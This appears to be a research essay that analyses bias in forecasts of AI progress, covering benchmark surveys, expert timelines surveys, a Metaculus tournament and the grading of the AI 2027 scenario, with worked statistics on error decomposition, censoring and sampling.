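While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. Many respondents therefore started from higher scores than those in the table.

Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts of benchmark scores were mostly right. It didn't separate bias from the rest of the squared error, but its published figures are enough to do so. The four errors average 6.6 points, and the mean squared error is 152.4. The square of the average error is 42.9, so bias appears to make up 28% of the squared error.

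Four questions are too few to support that figure. The errors have a standard deviation of 12 points, so their average has a standard error of 6 points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from about −13 to +26 points. That range includes both zero and biases several times larger than the estimate.

The 28% also overstates the bias, because a squared average is never negative. Even unbiased forecasts will miss by some amount on average over four questions, and the square of that average will typically be 25% of the mean squared error. Subtracting the square of the standard error, 36.5, from the squared average error, 42.9, corrects for this and leaves 6.4, or 4% of the mean squared error.

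The share of the error that comes from bias also depends on the scale. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), spread out scores near 0% and 100%, where a single percentage point can represent a lot of progress. On this scale, the average error is +0.27 with a standard error of 0.34, and its square makes up only 17% of the mean squared error, less than unbiased forecasts would typically produce. The share is lower than in percentage points because the one overestimate, on SWE-Bench Verified, makes up 18% of the squared error instead of 8%, so it cancels more of the underestimates in the average.

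The other two components of Theil's decomposition are equally unreliable. Regressing the four outcomes on the forecasts gives a slope of 0.80, and the slope component makes up 8% of the squared error and the residual 64%. But with only four questions, even perfectly calibrated forecasters would show a slope component of 25% on average. Medians from a single survey also can't separate noise from chance, although a median of more than 300 people should contain little individual noise.

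A single outcome can change these estimates. Epoch AI first recorded the best OSWorld score as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. With the earlier figure, the squared average error would be 20% of the total instead of 28%. Without Cybench, the average error would be 2.1 points. With errors of this size, an analyst would need about 27 independent benchmarks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real bias of 6.6 points.

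The four questions are enough to show that this group's bias was far smaller than the 37.6 points of the first MATH forecast. The group's stated uncertainty was also reasonable. Between 127 and 149 respondents per benchmark gave valid 80% intervals, and on average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those intervals contained the outcome. The share was lowest for Cybench, at 70%.

Epoch AI identified two possible causes of the forecasting error on Cybench from the few dozen written explanations. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the existing trend. Many others thought labs would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because those scores would attract scrutiny. If the second group was large, part of the error came from misjudging what companies would report, and that part is weak evidence about how people judge technical progress.

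The survey also covered outcomes other than benchmark scores, and the median forecast was less accurate on those. Respondents expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025. It reached $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals included that figure.

The organisers had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have produced $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. Measured as a ratio, the outdated figure would then account for about half of the miss. The rest came from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year, when many respondents had extrapolated twofold or threefold growth.

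The respondents overestimated public concern about technology. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and the outcome was 0.625%, up from about 0.4%. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to attract much more attention. This shows that the group didn't simply guess low on everything, although the question wasn't about AI progress.

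Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models: 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. All three ratings rose. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time.

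Forecasters who did well in 2025 could still underestimate progress in 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, published forecasts for software engineering on 14 January 2026. The following month she wrote on Planned Obsolescence that they already felt "much too conservative".

### The expert panel's forecasts against 2026

LEAP's panellists expected slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. Much of what the panellists forecast for 2026, and even for 2030, had already happened by the autumn of 2026. Benjamin Todd, himself a panellist, collected the comparisons in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which reports that the top FrontierMath score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026.

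*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert forecast a score of 75% for the end of 2030, and the median member of the public forecast 50%. The record on a benchmark can't fall unless somebody revises the test, so these forecasts will turn out at least 19 and 44 points too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that only 23% of the experts and 6% of the public expected the benchmark to be saturated by the end of 2030, and the white paper defines saturation as a score of at least 90%. Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which he describes as more bullish than most.

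The best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), the set of difficult programming problems, reached the forecast level even sooner. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, and concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

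A reader replied that the problem set was very small. It had 15 problems, so each was worth nearly 7 points. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved only one problem, and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 solved five. With 15 problems, luck typically moves a score of 33% by about 12 points, so the 19-point gap between the forecast for 2026 and the result could be partly luck. But Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Whether the best score was 33% or 53%, within weeks of the survey AI had reached the level that the median expert expected for 2030.

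The panel also forecast time horizons, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon of any model was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's forecast and just below the other two, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October he thought that was on track.

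Forecasts about the use of AI were closer. Most panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters also expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right.

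The largest miss may turn out to be on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems of which only one had been solved when the panel answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked for the chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one. Experts gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but that formal validation could take several years. If the 2027 question resolves as yes, a forecast of 10% will have a squared error of 0.81, and Todd's forecast of 7% will have a slightly larger one.

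Some of those low numbers had little to do with what AI could do, and could have come from people who expected rapid progress. Many sceptical panellists pointed out that the rules require at least two years between publishing a solution and awarding the prize, which they thought made 2027 and even 2030 almost impossible. Others argued that current systems could apply known techniques but couldn't supply the new concepts such a problem demands. Todd similarly expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original insight.

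A weakness of Todd's tally is that he wrote it in October 2026, before many of the forecasts fell due. A forecast of the highest score reached by some date can prove too low at any time before then, but it can't be shown to be too high until the date arrives. Underestimates therefore show up in an early tally before overestimates do. For example, Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion for the leading labs' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too optimistic, but this could not be confirmed in October.

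Waiting longer can't make the forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro more accurate, because their errors can only grow. But the timing does mean that an average over the questions scored so far would overstate the panel's bias.

### Straight lines, old trends and typical models

Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this. He had been treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%, but came to see it as the same amount of progress as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, compared with 0.20 for 10% to 12% and 0.81 for 10% to 20%, so his later view is about right.

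If most forecasters extrapolate linearly, they should underestimate scores on benchmarks that start low and overestimate them on benchmarks near their ceiling. AI Digest's results fit this only loosely. The overestimate was on SWE-Bench Verified, where scores were already high, but the forecast for FrontierMath, which started lowest, was almost perfect. Some of the people who overestimated SWE-Bench Verified had also reasoned explicitly from the S-shaped curve, arguing that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part.

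Hypermind's forecasts of MATH scores covered several years, so they allow a sharper test. A straight line from the starting score of 6.9% to the roughly 50% forecasters expected in June 2025 would have passed through about 17% in June 2022. A straight line in log-odds, which is an S-shaped curve in ordinary scores, would have passed through about 12%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for that date, so they had allowed for the curve but underestimated the speed of progress. In log-odds, the score rose nearly four times as far in the first year as they expected.

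Another complaint, that forecasters ignore trends, fits some cases but not others. Some of the explanations for Cybench support it, as does Hypermind's 2022 MMLU forecast, which was lower than the score Steinhardt could work out from published techniques. But the trend available for MATH in 2021 was misleading. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and they thought substantial progress would need better algorithms. A forecaster who followed their evidence closely would have expected little progress. Many of AI Digest's respondents did extrapolate AI revenue, but revenue then grew faster than the rate they had used.

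Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found that trends changed speed. Three of four measures of AI capability sped up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth showed no acceleration. It was built from a machine learning test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it also had little data from before the change. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a value halfway between the fast trend and the slow one.

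That choice was defensible if both trends looked equally likely. But when the faster trend continued, the choice made the forecasts for every benchmark wrong in the same direction. A forecaster who mistakes such a shared shock for bias and adds a fixed amount to every future forecast will forecast too high if progress slows.

The last explanation is that people picture a typical model when the question is about the best one. Suppose ten labs each release a model, and the scores have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 8 points. The best of the ten will score about 62% on average, so someone who correctly forecasts the typical score will be about 12 points too low. This error would recur on every question of this kind, and adding a constant to the forecasts would correct it.

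This explanation can't be complete, since it wrongly predicts underestimates on SWE-Bench Verified too. Survey organisers also usually show the current best score, so most people probably start from that score and estimate how much it will rise. Forecasters may still make a subtler version of the mistake. When Steinhardt forecast MATH scores for 2023, he listed several possible improvements and expected only some of them to arrive, but most did. Many teams work on a prominent benchmark at once, and only one of them has to find a combination that works to set a new record.

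Recorded scores also depend on which systems were tested. The RE-Bench outcome for 2025 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. If so, the nearly perfect forecast of 1.1 would have been an underestimate too.

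## Bias in researchers' predicted dates for AI milestones

Benchmark forecasters predict a score on a fixed day, so everyone knows when to check the answer. ESPAI respondents instead read a description of an achievement and predict when it will become feasible. This makes bias harder to measure, because many of the tasks aren't feasible yet, and only those that arrived soonest have a known date to compare with the predictions.

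### From three answers to one curve

Respondents to the AI Impacts (2022) survey typed numbers into empty boxes, without drawing or seeing a curve. Half gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues removed about 8% of the answers about dates before fitting the rest, mostly because the removed answers were incomplete or gave a later year a lower probability than an earlier one. They kept answers of "never" and entered them as 100 million years.

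The gamma curve they fitted to each person's three points has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found some bad distortions. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. However, the combined forecast hardly moved when he switched to curves that match every answer exactly.

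The method of combining the curves matters more. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because answers of "never" push the average for a 50% chance that machines can do every occupation to 784,000 years. Grace and colleagues instead average everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year, which was lower than the average in the early years and higher in the late ones on all six questions he checked. He had very low confidence that the median was the better choice.

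Scoring depends on the forecasts for the early years. Suppose five researchers give a task chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 30% and 62% of becoming feasible by 2026. The average is 20% and the median is 5%. With 30 such tasks, the average implies that six will be feasible by 2026, while the median implies one or two.

Adamczewski also combined the answers to two questions. Some respondents had estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others had estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. The questions mean nearly the same thing, but the answers were about 70 years apart.

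| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions merged, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Grace and colleagues published 2116 for occupations, and Adamczewski's rerun of their method gave 2110. His own method left the 50% year for each separate question much the same, so the move to 2073 comes almost entirely from merging the questions. An analyst can therefore shift the headline date by decades without changing any answers.

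### Why known dates make everyone look slow

Suppose an unbiased researcher in 2016 gives each of 30 milestones a 20% chance of arriving by 2026 and a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and these probabilities are exactly right. By 2026, about six have arrived, all at least 14 years before her 50% date. An analyst who compares predicted with actual dates will conclude that she badly underestimated AI progress. This problem, which statisticians call censoring, arises because the 24 milestones that would balance the average don't have arrival dates yet, and some won't for decades.

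A fair test compares how many of the 30 milestones have been reached with the sum of the probabilities the forecaster gave to "reached by now". Here the sum is 30 × 0.2 = 6, so six reached milestones are no sign of bias. If the milestones are independent, an unbiased forecaster will see eleven or more reached only about 3% of the time, so eleven would be good evidence that she underestimated how many would be reached. It would be weaker evidence if several were reached at once because of one breakthrough.

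### The 2016 survey

Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, ran this test on the 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey. The survey counts a task as "feasible" if a lab could build a system to do it within a year. He therefore took the probabilities for five and a half years after the survey and compared them with what AI had publicly achieved one year after that date, in February 2023. The median answers implied that AI would achieve about nine of the tasks. He judged that it had achieved ten, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because some of the judgments were uncertain.

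The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore also tried making all their dates earlier or later by factors of 1.2 and 1.5. Every change made the score worse, raising it to between 0.24 and 0.29.

He didn't split the score into parts, but his table of median answers makes it possible. Interpolating linearly between the 10%, 50% and 90% points gives each task a probability of being achieved within five and a half years of the survey. These probabilities add up to 9.2 and produce a Brier score of 0.22. The total is off by 0.8 tasks out of 32, an average error of less than 3 percentage points per task. The square of that average error is the contribution from bias, and it makes up only about 0.3% of the score.

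The experts got the total right but weren't very good at predicting which tasks AI would achieve. Someone who had given every task a 31% chance (10 of 32) would have scored about as well. By the same interpolation, the experts gave AI an 80% chance of beating the best humans at the game Angry Birds, which it hadn't done, and a 14% chance of answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert, which it had.

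The near-perfect total also depends on how the analyst reads the answers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) gives the full spread of answers for some of the tasks, each answered by 13 to 26 people. For translation, the median answer for a 50% chance was 7 years, but the average was 10.8. Levermore also used only the half of respondents who had estimated years. The other half gave lower probabilities for some tasks, such as 27.5% instead of 50% for a Top 40 song by 2026. Using averages or including the other half would reduce the expected number of tasks and make the group's forecasts look slower.

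Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 32 tasks and set them beside the forecasts from 2022. These are some of the years by which the median respondent saw a 50% chance:

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
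| Answer easily searchable questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
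| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander counted six tasks that arrived earlier than the 2016 forecast and six that were late, and he saw no consistent bias. (His table seems to show seven or eight late ones, depending on how one treats half a year.) But early arrivals become known before late ones, so an unbiased group's forecasts should show more early tasks than late ones at this stage. If anything, his count suggests the 2016 respondents expected slightly too much progress.

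### Who decides that a task is feasible

Levermore and Alexander disagreed about only one of the 32 tasks. Alexander thought AI could write a good history essay by 2023, and Levermore didn't.

Levermore reversed two other rulings, on the video game StarCraft and on explaining moves in computer games, after readers of the forum version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, sent him comments and sources. The reversals moved the experts' Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21, nearly as much as making all their dates 1.2 times earlier did. In another forum discussion of the post, he declined to rescore the tasks for GPT-4. OpenAI seemed to have finished developing its abilities by February 2023, but he counted only what labs had disclosed by then. He thought this rule probably made his count too low, since labs may achieve things they don't announce.

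Alexander's three judges agreed that the poker task was complete. In 2019 a program called Pluribus had beaten professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion. But his tables conflict on two other tasks, transcribing speech and building a 3D model of a scene from a video. He marks both as achieved when he scores the 2016 survey and as not achieved when he scores the 2022 one, so his total is either eleven or nine.

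Ten years have passed since the 2016 survey, which allows a stronger test. Interpolating the same median answers gives a forecast of about 18.5 tasks achieved by mid-2026. No one appears to have published new rulings on the whole list. Of the 22 tasks that Levermore judged not yet achieved in 2023, eleven involve language, music, writing or mathematics, and most of the others involve games or robotics. If judges now accepted eight or nine of those eleven and nothing else, the total would match the forecast. If they accepted all eleven, the total would be 21, which is still within the normal range for an unbiased group.

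### The 2022 survey

Alexander judged the 2022 respondents much more harshly. Nine tasks had arrived earlier than the respondents predicted, and none had arrived on time or late. But he was writing in 2023 and their earliest predicted date was 2024, so no task could have been late.

Three of the nine shouldn't count as forecasts. AI had already mastered poker, writing simple Python programs and grouping unfamiliar images before the survey opened, but the organisers kept these tasks so that the list would stay the same. Respondents who predicted 2027 for poker were wrong about what AI could already do. Alexander considers whether people assumed they had misunderstood the question, since a survey about the future would be unlikely to include something AI could already do.

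That leaves 29 tasks, of which six had arrived. Alexander doesn't give the probability for each task, but he reports that respondents had given eight of his nine early arrivals less than a 10% chance of arriving by the time they did. If the average chance across the 29 tasks was 10%, we would expect 2.9 to have arrived, and six or more would arrive by luck about 6% of the time. The true average was probably below 10%, because most of the predicted dates were about five years away, and this makes the result look more like bias than luck.

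However, Alexander's judges credited five of the six to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those five tasks to take between four and ten years. That was a serious error, but it is close to a single error counted five times. The evidence will improve soon, since 22 of the 32 tasks had predicted dates of 2027 or earlier.

### Unsolved mathematics in the 2023 and 2024 surveys

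In 2023 AI Impacts added seven tasks to its survey, including one in which AI is given a list of famous, long-standing mathematics problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and has to solve one without further human input. Grace and colleagues reported a 50% chance of this within 27 years, or by 2050, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. According to Todd, the median estimate in December 2024 was about 2054.

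In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. If the judges find that at least one solution met the condition about human input, the 2024 forecast was about 28 years too late.

Censoring also distorts this kind of figure, since the problem has a date only because AI solved it so early. A better measure is the probability that respondents gave to a solution by now. If the chance of success is the same every year until it happens, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by autumn 2026. The assumption is crude, but it fits the early part of the 2023 curve for machines that can do every task. It gives 11% after four years and 21% after eight, compared with the survey's 10% and 20%.

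The same assumption allows a small version of the fair test for 2023. Grace and colleagues listed the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years:

- recreating the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years)
- replicating a machine learning paper (12)
- wiring a house (17)
- researching and writing a machine learning paper (19)
- proving publishable theorems (22)
- solving a famous open problem (27)

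The chances of these milestones arriving within three years add up to about 0.7, so one arrival is unremarkable. The theorem task would be a second if judges decided that AI now routinely finds and proves new theorems worthy of top journals. If the group's forecasts were unbiased, two or more milestones would arrive in that time about 15% of the time.

The mathematics forecast was a large miss, but it can't show on its own that researchers predict dates that are too late across the whole list. Rulings on the two machine learning tasks could change that. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible by 2033, so judges will eventually have many more forecasts to assess.

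### Who takes part

Participation bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. It is separate from forecast bias, because a group can represent AI researchers poorly and still predict AI progress well. But an analyst needs to know whether the respondents were typical before concluding that AI researchers in general underestimate progress.

The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues tested a $50 reward on a small group, then offered it to everyone because it raised the response rate substantially. They kept the invitations vague to avoid attracting people with strong opinions, although the emails linked to earlier editions of the survey. On average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

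The organisers also compared random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

The shortage of industry researchers could matter, because they may know about results that their companies haven't published. But Grace and colleagues found that most background characteristics weren't significantly associated with forecasts of when AI would be able to do every task. The exception was region, as respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected this 11 years sooner than the others. They made up about 39% of those whose region was known, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would bring the combined forecast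 forward by less than a year.

The organisers could compare only what they found in public records, so they couldn't tell whether the people who ignored the invitation had different opinions about AI. The respondents don't seem to have been mainly enthusiasts, since only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would match humans at everything. Many may therefore have been working out an answer for the first time, as Alexander suspects. A researcher who works on computer vision or robot arms has little reason to have a considered view on pop songs or poker.

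## Forecasts that expected too much

Recent AI benchmark scores and mathematical results came sooner than most forecasters expected. Other measures of AI progress have fallen short of forecasts, sometimes in the same tournament. Some people who expected very fast progress also predicted dates that proved too early.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned a Metaculus tournament of 111 questions about AI, with cash prizes. Forecast horizons ranged from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had resolved clearly enough to test the forecasts for bias. Prieto (2023) did this in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, using the Metaculus Prediction, the site's weighted aggregate, as it stood when each question closed.

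Each forecast was a probability distribution, so Prieto could look up the percentile where the outcome fell. For example, if the crowd gave a 30% chance to a score of 60 or lower and the score came out at 60, the outcome fell at the 30th percentile. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always meant AI had progressed faster than the crowd expected.

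If forecasters are unbiased and state their uncertainty correctly, these percentiles will spread evenly from 0 to 100. Prieto checked this with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the share of outcomes below a given percentile and the share expected there. With 69 independent questions, a gap of more than about 16 percentage points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The gap was smaller, so there was no evidence of bias in the pooled questions.

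The picture changed when he separated the questions by subject:

| Category | Typical question | The crowd's forecasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmarks | Best result on a machine learning test | Too low |
| Computing power | Performance per dollar of the best graphics chip | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a subfield by some date | Too high |
| Economy | Market value of certain technology companies | Slightly too high, but within the range of luck |

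The confidence interval for benchmarks didn't overlap with those for computing power and publications, and it barely overlapped with the one for the economy.

Prieto doubted the conclusion that AI advances quickly on tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations and have little to do with training AI. The number of papers published in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of a field. Most of the questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

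Later results support his caution. Forecasters in AI Digest's survey for 2025 badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, which she called the reverse of the conventional wisdom. Forecasts on a subject can switch between too high and too low within a few years, so a correction fitted to the 2019 tournament could have made the 2025 forecasts worse.

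When the tournament forecasts were too high, they tended to be far too high. The outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd had been calibrated, four times as many outcomes would have fallen in the higher range as in the lower one. The distributions were therefore too narrow as well as too high, and lowering them would have fixed only part of the problem.

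In an earlier analysis of the Metaculus record, which Prieto cites, Charles Dillon found weak evidence in July 2021 that the crowd expected too much. Dillon used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, when the answer was still unclear. Among the resolved questions, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that 17.5 of these developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the probabilities were correct, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. But a general slowdown in AI could have affected many questions at once, which makes the result less surprising.

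The average error on those 41 questions was about −16 percentage points. The square of that average accounts for about 12% of the crowd's Brier score of 0.203, or 10% after subtracting what luck alone would typically produce. Readers could not have detected this error from the score alone, because the expected score would have been almost exactly the same if all the crowd's probabilities had been right.

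The crowd also seems to have expected too much on questions about when something would happen, though the evidence is thin. It had given five of these events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time Dillon checked. Only two had resolved that way, and a third arguably should have. On the 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than forecast eight times and slower eight times. But only two of the 16 outcomes fell in the middle half of the crowd's distribution, compared with the eight expected from a calibrated crowd. Some of the surprises had little to do with AI research. For example, Bitcoin miners pushed up the price of graphics chips, and on some tests nobody seemed to have tried for a better score.

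### Opposite biases that cancel out

Prieto's result matters for any attempt to split squared errors into parts. In an invented example, a tournament has 20 questions on benchmarks and 20 on publications. The errors average +10 points on benchmarks and −10 points on publications, with a standard deviation of 12 points within each category.

| Part of the squared error | All 40 questions pooled | Each category separately |
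| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 0 | 100 |
| Everything else | 244 | 144 |
| **Mean squared error** | 244 | 244 |

An analyst who pools the questions will find no bias and attribute all 244 units of squared error to noise, chance and perhaps misreaction. She might then recruit more forecasters to average out the noise, but this would not reduce the 100 units that come from bias if the new forecasters shared it. Raising every benchmark forecast by 10 points and lowering every publication forecast by 10 would remove 41% of the squared error.

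A percentile test can also miss the problem. If these forecasters state an uncertainty of 15.6 points, the square root of 244, the pooled percentiles will spread almost evenly from 0 to 100. The biases show up only when the categories are separated, with an average percentile of about 69 for benchmarks and 31 for publications.

The pooled bias also depends on the mix of questions. With 30 questions on benchmarks and 10 on publications, the same forecasters would show a pooled bias of +5 points. They will therefore appear to underestimate AI if the organiser asks mostly about benchmarks, and to overestimate it if most of the questions are about publications.

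Splitting the questions into ever smaller groups doesn't solve the problem, because luck alone can move the average of a few errors well away from zero, as it may have done with the four percentage scores in AI Digest's survey. Choosing the categories before looking at the errors helps. Prieto's four categories came from the kinds of question in the tournament, which leaves less room for picking groups that happen to look biased.

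### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It includes many numbers that readers could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) concluded that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo revised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in.

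A pace of 65% means that a year of real progress covered what the scenario covered in about eight months. The leading company's valuation illustrates this roughly. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months later. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, after about six months. That suggests a pace of between a third and a half, and Lifland put it at 44% in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

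Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which Lifland and Kokotajlo considered less informative than direct measures of ability. They therefore combined the predictions within each category before combining the categories, which gave an overall figure of 58% to 66%, depending on the method. Weighting all 15 equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The individual results were mixed. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of software problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the team originally published, which contained a mistake.

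The worst figure was 17%, for how much AI speeds up the companies' own work on AI software. Kokotajlo argued that the figure is misleading because the team's estimate of the speed-up in early 2025 was too high, and that the speed-up then grew about as fast as they had expected, from a lower base. If he is right, the error is closer to a constant bias than to a misjudged rate of growth, and subtracting a fixed amount would remove most of it. However, the speed-up is hard to observe, and he and Lifland were estimating both the starting point and the growth.

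By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They had also changed their method, for instance by dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, so part of the rise may come from the new selection of predictions. The scenario's revenue forecast had become too low. Todd notes that it put the leading company at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

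Then in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than the scenario had predicted. They derived this from METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was advancing, which METR thought could be much too high or much too low. If the estimate is right, the scenario went from too fast on this measure in the first grading to too slow nine months later.

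### Why a most likely year is not a median

Even a pace of 65% doesn't show that Kokotajlo and colleagues expected too much. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

A forecaster's most likely year and her median year differ because AI could arrive at most a few years early but many decades late. Suppose she gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, and 48% after 2029. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2029. If she writes a story in which the milestone arrives in 2027, there is a 75% chance that it will arrive later, even if her probabilities are correct. An analyst who treats the story's date as her median will wrongly conclude that her forecast was biased.

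In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but he thought it valuable to work out specific possibilities even if any one of them is unlikely. He also said that the scenario's overall timeline was close to the median forecast of one team member, Kokotajlo, when they began writing. By the time they published it, the scenario had become a most likely case rather than a median one.

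Judged by the same evidence that made the scenario look too fast, team member Lifland's own median forecast looks too slow. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, reports that his median date for a superhuman coder had been 2030. In February 2026, he and Kokotajlo calculated that progress at 65% of the scenario's pace would lead to full automation of coding in late 2027, or in mid-2028 if growth in computing power and staff slowed. This comparison assumes that the pace of 2025 would continue, which nobody could know at the time.

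### Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026

Kokotajlo had published a similar story in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. His essay "What 2026 Looks Like" described each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) went through the essay with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

Most of his technical predictions held up. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, then to write "notes to self" before answering, and then to work in groups, which he called bureaucracies and developers now call agents. He predicted that AI companies would spend more than $100 million on training and earn it back by 2023. He also expected AI assistants to be the theme of 2026.

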